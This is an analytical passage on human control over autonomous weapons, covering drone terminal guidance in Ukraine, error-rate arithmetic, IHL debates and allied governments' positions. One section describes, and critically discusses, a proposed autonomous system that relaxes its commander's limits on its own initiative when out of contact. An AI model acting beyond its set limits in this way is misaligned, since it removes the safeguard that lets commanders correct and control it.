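Many of the Ukrainian drones that people call autonomous guide themselves only on the final approach, and people still decide whether to engage. A pilot steers a small drone towards the target by live video and marks an object on the screen. Software then guides the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. It reports that this guidance raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%, and that crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

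This is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used so far, because a person has picked the object. It is closer to per-action approval followed by a short period when recall may be impossible. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts the self-guided stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres a second. In 40 seconds, a bus could pull up beside the target.

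The lock on the target can also fail. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Reportedly, no person chose the change of course or the debris. Approving a particular object controls the strike only if the software keeps following that object.

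Other reports describe more autonomy, though not everywhere. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. In August, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could complete the task after losing contact. A source quoted in *Знайшов*, Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, praised software that could spot a target from a kilometre away when the pilot might not see it at all. A pilot who cannot see the target is choosing a box that software has drawn on a screen, and has little independent basis for refusing it.

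Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered a small commercial AI computer from the wreckage, with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. Both accounts come from Ukraine, which is under attack by these weapons, so the details call for some caution. The recovered code is still unusually direct evidence, because it can show outsiders something about what the drone was looking for.

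RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a drone with autonomous guidance needs no link to its operator, so jamming that link doesn't affect it. Without a link, the operator may also be unable to call it back. A force that buys such drones for their resistance to jamming should assume that it will often have no veto, and set the mission limits accordingly.

### How many wrong engagements to expect

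Suppose 200 civilian vehicles cross the mission area while the drone is active, and the software mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for radar lorries. If the drone sees every vehicle and strikes every match, it will strike one civilian vehicle on average (200 × 0.005 = 1).

Each vehicle has a 99.5% chance of getting through safely. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 get through is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one wrong engagement. With half the exposure, 100 vehicles, the expected number of wrong engagements falls by half to 0.5, but the chance of at least one falls only to about 39%. This is because some nights would have had several errors, and avoiding one of them still leaves another.

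The limits affect these figures in different ways:

| Mission | Civilian vehicles exposed | Error rate | Expected wrong engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mission | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| Half the exposure | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Ends at two, when 150 vehicles have passed | 150 | 0.5% | 0.75 | 53% |
| Leaves out the road, which 180 vehicles use | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% |
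| Narrower target profile | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| At most two engagements | 200 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 63% |

A time limit helps only to the extent that it keeps the drone away from traffic. Ending the mission at two halves its length, but most of the vehicles have already passed by then. Excluding the road from the search area avoids far more traffic, provided the drone knows its own location. If the enemy feeds it false satellite-navigation signals, the drone might search the road while its records show it inside the permitted rectangle.

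Capping the number of engagements does little here, because a cap cannot prevent the first mistake and there are usually two or fewer mistakes even without one. The figures in the last row also assume that the drone has not already used a missile on a real radar. The stop condition about nearby vehicles protects a bus standing beside a radar lorry, but not a lone bus that the software mistakes for the lorry.

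A human reviewer who caught nine out of ten wrong matches before approving engagements would reduce the expected number of wrong engagements to 0.1 per mission, the same reduction as leaving out the road. A force that did both would expect one wrong engagement in a hundred such missions, if the reviewer stayed as careful when mistakes became rare.

All of this depends on knowing the error rate. If the true rate tonight is 2%, perhaps because the army tested the software only in daylight, the original mission would produce four wrong engagements on average, and the chance of at least one is 98%. Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but it takes many vehicles. If the true rate were 0.5%, a test on 600 civilian vehicles would still produce no errors about 5% of the time, so a force needs roughly 600 clean trials, in conditions like tonight's, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below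 0.5%. Limits on area and time still help when the rate is unknown, because exposing fewer vehicles reduces the expected number of errors whatever the rate is, but the commander cannot judge from those limits alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The calculation also assumes that one error does not make another more likely, which is doubtful for software. Suppose the software is nearly perfect but always mistakes one model of well-drilling lorry for a radar, and that a convoy of ten such lorries crosses the plain one night in ten. The average is still one wrong match a night. The chance of any error on a given night is now only 10%, but when the convoy crosses, the software marks all ten lorries as radars.

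The cap on engagements limits the damage here, because the drone can hit at most two vehicles in the convoy. But if the coalition has five drones running the same software, each with two missiles, together they can destroy the whole convoy without any drone exceeding its limit. The cap should therefore apply to the mission as a whole, which requires the drones to share a count or the commander to give each one a smaller allowance. Numerical limits have some precedent in law. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

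The original mission would be unlawful on the ICRC's reading of the law. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if it involves activating an autonomous weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and a 63% chance surely meets that standard. It is much harder to say whether a 10% chance does, and the ICRC does not express its standard as a percentage.

### When does somebody make the legal decision?

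The drone fires at ten past two. A person must have judged the attack lawful, and any such judgement must have happened at midnight, when the commander last considered the attack. The ICRC, which treats each attack as starting when the weapon is activated, agrees on this point. It cites a landmine treaty that applies several rules when someone lays a mine.

A government that favours bounded missions can argue from this that a commander who assessed the mission properly at midnight has made the decision the law requires. The ICRC starts from the same premise but concludes that, because the commander must judge every possible strike in advance, only missions with very few possible outcomes can meet this requirement. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful also continues after activation, so instructions given beforehand are not enough. If using a different weapon is feasible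 and would allow someone to intervene and reduce civilian harm, the commander may have to use it.

Human Rights Watch argued that authorising a mission well in advance is not enough. It told the expert group in May 2025 that control should be exercised "at the time of attack, not long before". Its main concern was that a strike's proportionality can change after authorisation, and it thought a stop switch could solve this only if the operator had time to use it.

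The delay between the human decision and the weapon's effect matters less than how much the commander left undecided. Every weapon has some delay. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch, and few people would say that nobody decided on the attack. The crew of an ordinary cruise missile chose a particular building and could study what was around it. The commander of the drone chose only a kind of lorry, so there was no particular place to study.

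That suggests matching the limits to how fast the relevant facts change. A clinic on the plain will still be there at four o'clock, so the commander can exclude it at midnight. The commander can't know at midnight where a bus will break down, so avoiding one requires either a sensor that can detect it or a person watching. The military advantage of a strike can also be fairly stable. The ICRC allows a commander attacking an air-defence system to judge each radar strike as part of the attack on the whole system, so the value of a strike need not depend on which of the two lorries the drone finds first.

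Whether the strike is proportionate depends on the transport flight. If headquarters cancels the flight at one o'clock, a strike that seemed proportionate at midnight may no longer be. The commander could therefore authorise the mission only until half past one, and extend it once the transports are in the air. If the link failed before then, the commander couldn't extend the authority and it would expire. This meets much of Human Rights Watch's objection, but it also means an enemy could protect the radars by jamming the link.

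Human Rights Watch also argued that armies may not keep to their limits, a problem that better limits do not solve. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but once armies owned the weapons, they repeatedly fired them into cities and towns. A mission area drawn in software would be even easier to move than an artillery battery. An army that develops bounded missions for empty plains will be able to use them in towns, and under pressure it may be tempted to. A commander can accept this argument and still think that a particular mission is lawful.

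### "Meaningful human command"

Some researchers think the problem is the word "control". Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) offers its title as an alternative phrase. The idea is that command can keep people responsible for a weapon without requiring constant direct control. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", in which people would set out before deployment what the system may do in a range of situations. They are modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. The directives are close to a detailed set of mission limits, but with clearer responsibility for whoever wrote them.

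*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by basing it on mission command, a tradition that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander states an operation's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines in a similar way. They argue that constant human control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and fails when an enemy jams the link. They also dismiss the worry that nobody will be responsible, because in their view a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's deployment.

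Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a story about an unarmed robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to contact the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it halfway through and approves. They present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

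Letting a machine relax its instructions when circumstances change seems sensible for a medical evacuation, where delay would hardly help the soldier. For a weapon, it would remove the main safeguard of a bounded mission. Limits matter most when the link is down, because nobody can then correct a mistake. An earlier version of the UN draft, on which Article 36 commented in 2024, would have required states to ensure that a system could not change its own mission parameters without appropriate human control and judgement. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can be confident that a machine will behave predictably, but that confidence is harder to justify if the machine may relax its instructions.

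In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept that people can be meaningfully involved through authority they hold beforehand. But they warn that when a system acts alone within a defined set of missions, its apparent reliability encourages people to defer to it, and responsibility spreads across everyone who designed, approved and used it. This is automation bias at the planning stage, since a planner can copy last night's mission area into tonight's order as easily as an operator can click through a queue of targets. Annett and Giordano's proposals include compulsory human checkpoints when an operation escalates and auditable decision logs. For the mission on the plain, a useful log would record who drew the mission area, what they knew about the traffic, and which error rate they assumed.

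Suppose the link is down and the drone finds a radar lorry fifty metres outside the rectangle. Destroying the lorry would serve the commander's intent, which was to protect the transports. A subordinate with the freedom that Hepworth and colleagues describe might well fire. A drone on a bounded mission must hold fire, because it has no access to the commander's reason for drawing the line there, which was to keep it away from the road.

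## What do allied governments require of the people who use these weapons?

The commander on the plain can give the midnight order only if the commander's own state permits bounded missions. This can be hard to find out, because a state makes rules about human control at four layers and its diplomats mostly talk about the top two.

### Four layers of rules

At the top is the state's reading of what IHL requires of everyone. Allies are not all bound by the same treaties. Germany, France, Britain, Australia and South Korea are parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not. Customary law binds those three to many of the same rules, though they do not always agree with their allies about which ones.

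A government can use national policy to require more of its own forces than it thinks the law does, for ethical reasons or because it doubts that a weapon is ready. A defence minister can usually change such a policy without consulting anyone abroad.

Rules of engagement turn law and policy into orders for a particular operation. They might allow strikes on radars but not on lorries, or reserve some decisions for a senior officer. Armed forces usually keep the rules secret because an enemy who knows them can exploit them.

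Finally, somebody has to configure the weapon's settings, including the mode the crew selects, the score above which the software treats an object as a target, and what the drone does if it loses its link.

Suppose two allies each send a drone over the plain. Both governments believe the law does not require a person to approve every strike, and both have a policy of "appropriate" human judgement. The first ally's rules of engagement allow bounded missions against radars anywhere away from the roads. The second ally's rules require a colonel to approve each strike, because one of its drones killed villagers last month. The two governments could sign the same statement in Geneva, and their drones would still behave differently. States that disagree about the law can also operate their drones the same way. If one state thinks the law requires approval for each strike and another merely wants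 approval for tonight, both will set their drones to wait for it.

Each layer is supposed to be at least as strict as the one above it, but nothing guarantees this. In the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, the officer's order meant only "prepare", but the console settings turned it into permission to fire. The layers also change at different speeds. A government may hold the same view of the law for decades, but it can rewrite a policy in months and rules of engagement overnight, and an operator can change a setting in seconds. So although a state's legal position is the easiest layer to look up, it is a rather poor guide to what its drones will do on a given day.

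### What governments said the law requires

The clearest comparison of legal positions comes from an online meeting of the UN expert group on 28 May 2025. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier and more indirectly. He also asked which circumstances should determine how much control is necessary and when. Varella summarised the answers for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. Because this is a summary, it is better evidence of the broad positions than of the exact words used.

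Australia, Brazil, France and Germany were among the states that said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said control would not necessarily be required at the moment of selection and engagement, and that the level of control would depend on the weapon and the context. Even the ICRC, which generally reads the law strictly, asked for control over the weapon's effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, rather than direct physical control at all times.

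Austria came closest to disagreeing. It said that control is always needed, during both development and engagement, and that indirect and direct control differ in quality as well as timing. On that view, a commander who sets limits at midnight may still be exercising control at ten past two, even if indirectly.

A government that answers "not always" can still insist on approval for every strike in a town. Ireland thought that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city, and that people should exercise more judgement where targets are hard to tell apart. It also wanted states to consider whether the weapon behaves predictably and can reliably comply with the law. France added how the system learns, how transparent it is, and whether the targets may change over time. The radar lorries on an empty plain are a fairly easy case by these tests, while requisitioned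 lorries among fleeing families are close to the hardest.

Human Rights Watch objected to the order of this reasoning. It thought the level of human control should determine whether a setting is suitable for the weapon, "not the other way around". A commander who starts from the fact that the plain is empty may conclude that little control is needed, and then have no safeguard when a convoy of refugees crosses it. Asking first what the drone can recognise, and whether anybody can stop it, might lead the commander to keep it off the plain until the refugees have gone.

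### The argument about the phrase

At the same meeting, governments divided quite differently over whether to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Germany and Ireland supported it, although Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

Russia said the phrase had no general relation to international law and was too subjective. The United States objected that the phrase was new, that IHL contained no such requirement, and that states already understood such terms in different ways. It said that treating judgement and control as one standard would make those differences worse. It wanted the group to set out the existing legal duties in detail, along with specific measures for carrying them out. It considered control of the weapon only one of these measures.

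The American complaint about vagueness has some merit, since governments cannot agree whether testing software in a laboratory counts as human control. But the standard in American policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is open to the same complaint. Austria answered the objection about novelty by pointing out that it is governments' job to add to the law and that they have often done so, as with the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

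Britain and Australia took positions in between. Britain accepted that human control is not itself a requirement of IHL, but argued that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about these weapons and control their effects. Australia agreed with the United States about the law but supported the phrase as a compromise, while the United States opposed it. Sorting allies into strict and permissive camps by their attitude to the phrase is therefore misleading, because it separates two governments with nearly the same legal position.

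Russia said that people can exercise control through limits on target types, duration, area and scale of use, and through testing and timely intervention. This describes a bounded mission in much the same way as France did. But Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, so its list commits it to nothing. China instead used a narrow definition. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group gave five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armies would want to buy such a weapon, so a prohibition on it would barely restrict them.

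Allies also use definitions to limit what a rule covers. Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United States wanted the UN text to describe autonomous weapons as systems that "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. The American delegation argued that this would exclude simple contact mines, which explode when touched and already have their own rules. Austria replied that it would also exclude all but one of the five loitering munitions described in the chair's background paper. "Identify" was back in the text by that December. A state may therefore accept a demanding standard of control but believe that a particular munition falls outside it, and an ally could not tell this from the standard alone.

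### The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy. Its main rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify when they must exercise it. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the common misconceptions that the directive banned autonomous weapons and required a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the directive.

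The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the judgement requires a person to determine, among other things, that the planned use shows "appropriate care" and complies with the law of war, any relevant treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The commander on the plain could make that determination at midnight. Its value depends partly on two other requirements in the directive, both of which would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003. Commanders and operators must be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must find its interface easy to understand.

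The 2023 version comes close to describing a bounded mission. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask for further human input. The drone that finds a radar lorry fifty metres outside its rectangle would therefore have to hold fire or contact its operator. American policy is written with bounded missions in mind and aims to make their limits reliable.

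The directive adds a review by senior officials to ordinary weapons testing. The U.S. Department of Defense says they must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions, which the 2023 revision widened. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon no longer requires senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. The drone over the plain would probably qualify if it could fire only at missiles coming towards it and an operator supervised it. A drone that searches for radars has a different purpose and would not fit that exemption. An exempt weapon must still meet the standard of human judgement, but no senior official outside its programme has to check that it does.

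How much human involvement is "appropriate" depends on the case. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary published by a law-of-war centre at West Point, suggests that a defensive system against drones may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a dense city. It also gives the hypothetical example of an operator on a destroyer in the Red Sea who launches a loitering munition at a suspected hostile vessel. The software tracks the vessel and the boats around it, but the operator must exercise judgement before authorising the engagement, which amounts to per-action approval even though the policy does not require it in general.

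The commentary goes further and says the standard requires people to remain able to understand, intervene in and override the weapon when necessary. That probably overstates what the directive requires, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" and does not prohibit such weapons. The Senate would also have had less reason to write an override into law if everyone agreed that "appropriate" already implied one.

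### The attempts to revise American policy in 2026

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June 2026 to turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a policy into a legal duty. Under the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, weapons would have to allow for supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and give the operators enough data to monitor them. They would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository.

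That draft would be hard to apply to a drone that has lost its link, because its design allows for supervision but nobody is supervising it. A strict reading would rule out bounded missions wherever the enemy can jam the link, while a loose one would require little more than a radio and an off switch. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it did not mean to discourage these weapons. The draft would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

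The president had ordered a different revision a few days earlier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum generally aims to speed up the adoption of military AI and remove "unnecessary barriers". But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. The Pentagon can meet both aims only if it can test and supervise new weapons as quickly as it buys them.

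A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the danger that a hurried update posed to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement over force. His questions concern what a revision might do, so they aren't evidence of its actual effects. For an ally, the yearly review may be the more important change. The policy stayed much the same between 2012 and 2023, so a partner could learn it once. Now a partner has to check which year's version an American weapon passed under.

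CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update will matter only if it changes what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive's definition depends on what a system does, but people still tend to apply it to the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Suppose software at headquarters compares the feeds from every drone over the plain, decides which lorry is a radar and sends the nearest drone to hit it. If reviewers examine only the drone, they may find a simple machine that goes where it is told. The software selected the target, but perhaps nobody reviewed that software as a weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its larger argument is that the United States should experiment with autonomy sooner, not that it should be more cautious.

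A contract dispute earlier in the year also bears on who makes American policy. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, but a government can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still keep strict rules of its own. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's conditions does mean, however, that the safeguard now depends on a policy that the government can rewrite, without a private contract behind it.

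American diplomats kept to their position on wording in March 2026, when they refused the term "human control" in part of the UN text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The expert group's final report that September still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

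### Britain: "context-appropriate human involvement"

The British government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In a submission to the UN secretary-general, described in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), Britain defined such weapons as those that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", or outside human responsibility and accountability. Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx guns, which pick their own targets in automatic mode. These guns are autonomous weapons by the usual definition, but not fully autonomous by Britain's, because an officer decides when to switch them on and can switch them off.

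The British promise therefore rules out a bounded mission only if it has too little human involvement for its circumstances, which Britain assesses case by case. Britain told the expert group in May 2025 that human judgement could cover where, when and how to use a weapon, what the legal risks are, and what is needed to control the effects. A British commander could make all of these judgements at midnight. Britain also says that the involvement must amount to meaningful human control, enough to satisfy its legal obligations, policies and ethical principles, so the new wording does not simply loosen the requirement.

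In 2026 people still disagreed about how close the British position was to the American one. The Lieber Institute's article says that the British position "closely mirrors" the American. Both governments prefer a standard that varies with context, and Britain did not join France, Germany and 37 other states in September 2025 when they declared the UN draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. But Britain supports the phrase that the United States rejects, and regards control as essential for complying with the law, while the United States calls it one measure among others. The two governments are more alike in how much they want to leave to their own commanders than in what they think the law is for. The article puts the Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic, central and eastern European members of NATO in the same flexible group as Britain.

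### France and Germany

France wants to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons, which operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It accepts "partially" autonomous weapons if people keep sufficient control through measures taken at every stage from design to use.

The French test classes the drone over the plain as partially autonomous, even though it finds and strikes a lorry without asking anyone, because a commander in the chain of command gave it a mission with limits. Under the UN draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon can count as autonomous even though a person has set the parameters of its targets. A French officer and an officer who uses the UN's terms could therefore agree about everything the drone does but disagree about whether it is a fully autonomous weapon.

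France gave the fullest account of any ally at the May 2025 meeting of how a bounded mission should work. It said people exercise control when they develop and program the system, and again when they define its operational framework. That framework could include the rules of engagement and mission parameters limited in time, space and objectives. France said the weapon's compliance with the law would depend on the quality of this framework. The operator must also be able to monitor whether the system is working reliably, and some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon when necessary and feasible.

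The word "feasible" matters most when the enemy jams the link, because the operator can then neither monitor the drone nor turn it off. France could still call the mission lawful if the framework was good enough to work without the operator. But its demand for monitoring suggests it would be uncomfortable with a long mission out of contact, though it did not give a maximum length.

Germany describes two kinds of human control, "in design" and "in use". Control in design covers choices made before the weapon is deployed, such as what the software may do by itself and how it shows a doubtful match. Control in use covers decisions by the people who deploy and supervise it. Germany wants both, to the degree that the weapon and the context require. According to the Lieber Institute, the German armed forces' guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside meaningful human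 oversight, and Germany's export controls support the same policy.

Germany takes a stricter legal position than the United States, Australia or Britain. It considers meaningful human control a legal requirement that follows from the basic principles of IHL. It also says that people must make the decision over life and death, but neither requirement specifies when they must make it.

The European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint military research, pays only for projects with meaningful human control over lethal decisions. This condition may influence weapons more than many diplomatic statements do, because it applies while engineers are still designing them. Its reach is limited, though, because European programmes rely heavily on American cloud services, algorithms and computing hardware. The Lieber Institute's article raises doubts about how far European governments can enforce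 their own standards in weapons that contain so much foreign technology. For example, a ministry may have a good rule for how its drone should handle a doubtful match but be unable to access the code that controls this.

### Australia, Turkey, South Korea and Israel

Of the allies that support the UN phrase, Australia is perhaps the most comfortable with bounded missions, since it counts design choices, mission parameters and testing as forms of control. A partner still can't tell from this whether Australian rules of engagement would permit a bounded mission over a populated valley.

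In September 2026, as the expert group prepared to adopt its final report, Turkey's delegate said the text does not oblige states to keep "constant direct human control" of a weapon throughout its use. This account comes from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. Few governments had asked for such control at every phase. The delegate added a more specific reservation, that Turkey understood the text not to preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

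This amounts to accepting bounded missions in principle, but the two examples are modest. Few people object to a drone that steers itself, and a drone that protects itself may fire only at what attacks it. The word "including" allows for other uses, such as hunting radars, but Turkey did not say it would use a drone that way.

Turkey's delegate was also unusually frank about the first layer. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and the delegate said that every "must" in the text reflects only the obligations each state already has. Two governments can therefore accept the same sentence but be bound by it to different degrees. Turkey added that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Many governments would want that protection, but it limits how far a partner can check the fourth layer for itself.

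South Korea agreed that new rules were needed and thought they would work only if clearly defined. It shared the American worry about confusion and would have preferred to discuss practical measures. If the phrase stayed in the text, South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation of what it meant. This position on the treaty text shows very little about what a South Korean battery commander must do before firing.

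Israel opposed the phrase too, although its military says it reserves the final decision to use force for a commander. Press accounts of Israel's Lavender system, repeated in the Lieber Institute's article on American policy, describe an error rate of about 10% and limits that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member. Israel has disputed the reporting on how it used the system. If the figures are right, a careful officer could have reviewed every strike individually and still approved many that another state would forbid. Because the permitted level of harm affects an officer's decisions at least as much as the approval requirement does, a partner has to look at the rules of engagement as well as the approval step.

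### Does Germany demand approval of each strike?

Germany told the expert group in May 2025 that direct control is not always necessary and that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects a target. This contradicts the common claim that Germany, unlike the United States, requires a person to approve every strike. The claim is correct about general US policy, since Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement.

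"People must make the decision over life and death" can mean that a person must decide to attack the radars tonight, knowing what the drone may hit and within what limits. The sentence is easy to misread as requiring someone to check each target. Germany's answer about timing fits the first meaning much better, as does its emphasis on control in design, which would matter less if an operator were going to check every target.

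Policy also doesn't settle what happens in an operation. In 2003, the US Air Force made Patriot crews ask permission before firing, a stricter rule than anything in Germany's general statements. Germany could likewise send forces to the plain with orders that an officer must approve each strike. The claim would then be true of that operation but still wrong about German law and policy.

Germany and the United States differ on why human control is necessary. Suppose an ally sends a drone across the plain with untested software and no limits on its targets, and by luck it hits only a radar. On the German view, the ally has probably broken the law because nobody had meaningful control over the attack. The United States would deny that lack of control is unlawful in itself. It would ask whether the people who launched the drone had taken the precautions and made the judgements that IHL requires.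 They had not, so both countries would condemn the strike. They are more likely to disagree about a well-tested drone whose operator loses contact for an hour, and Germany might then object to an attack it had no part in ordering.

### The allies compared

The table shows these positions by layer. A state may have a rule even where its cell is empty. Most of the empty cells are in the two right-hand columns, which cover the rules that largely determine what a drone does in a given operation. A partner would normally have to ask the state's own officers for the missing information.

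| State | Reading of the law | National policy | Rules of engagement | Weapon settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | IHL requires human judgement but has no separate rule of human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior review unless exempt; update ordered in June 2026 | | Under the 2023 directive, keep to the intended time and area, or stop or ask |
| Britain | Control is not itself a rule of IHL but is essential for obeying it | No weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | | |
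| France | Direct control is not always required | Prohibit "fully autonomous" weapons; allow "partially autonomous" ones under sufficient control | Can form part of a framework limited in time, space and objectives | Operator can monitor reliability, and deactivate where necessary and feasible |
| Germany | Meaningful human control is required, mostly before target selection | Control in design and in use; no lethal weapons outside meaningful human oversight | | |
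| Australia | Control is a means of obeying IHL and need not coincide with the strike | | | |
| Turkey | No duties beyond existing law; constant direct control is not required | | | |
| South Korea | New rules are needed, if clearly defined | | | |
| Israel | Opposes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a standard | Only a commander makes the final decision to use force, by the military's own account | | |

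## How much have governments agreed in common?

If a cell in that table is empty, a partner can check what the allies have accepted together, mainly in the text that the UN expert group worked on from 2024 to 2026 and in NATO's principles for military AI. Both commit governments to some form of human control but leave each government to decide whether a person must approve every strike.

### The UN draft of December 2025

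The 18 December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) was entirely provisional, because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed. Its central sentence said that context-appropriate human judgement and control were necessary to keep autonomous weapons within international law. The draft then gave a non-exhaustive list of five measures that states "should" take.

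The midnight order for the drone over the plain satisfies these measures fairly easily. The first requires a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations, and the commander did that before launch. The second limits target types, duration, area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own, which is almost a definition of a bounded mission. The third forbids the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. The fourth requires that people can switch the weapon off in time "and/or" that it carries a mechanism to destroy or disable it. Either is enough, so a drone cut off by jamming could comply by shutting itself down at four o'clock. The last confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, which covers radar lorries but, read literally, excludes soldiers on foot.

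The draft was equally compatible with per-action approval. It covered any weapon that *can* identify, select and engage a target without an operator, so it applied to the drone even when the crew had set it to wait for permission. States can set the number of autonomous engagements at zero if they want a person to approve each strike, or at two if they prefer the midnight order, and the draft gave no reason to prefer either number.

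The draft excluded some missions, such as an order to hunt radars anywhere until the fuel runs out, because that order has no perimeter. A separate clause prohibited using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. But the draft set no maximum area or duration, and allies could interpret words such as "significantly" differently. If the drone follows a radar lorry fifty metres outside its rectangle, one ally may consider that a significant change to the mission and another may consider it too small to matter.

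### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, although the official date is the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the adoption, so the first accounts came from people who had been in the room. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, covers a meeting the following week where the chair presented the report and governments commented on it.

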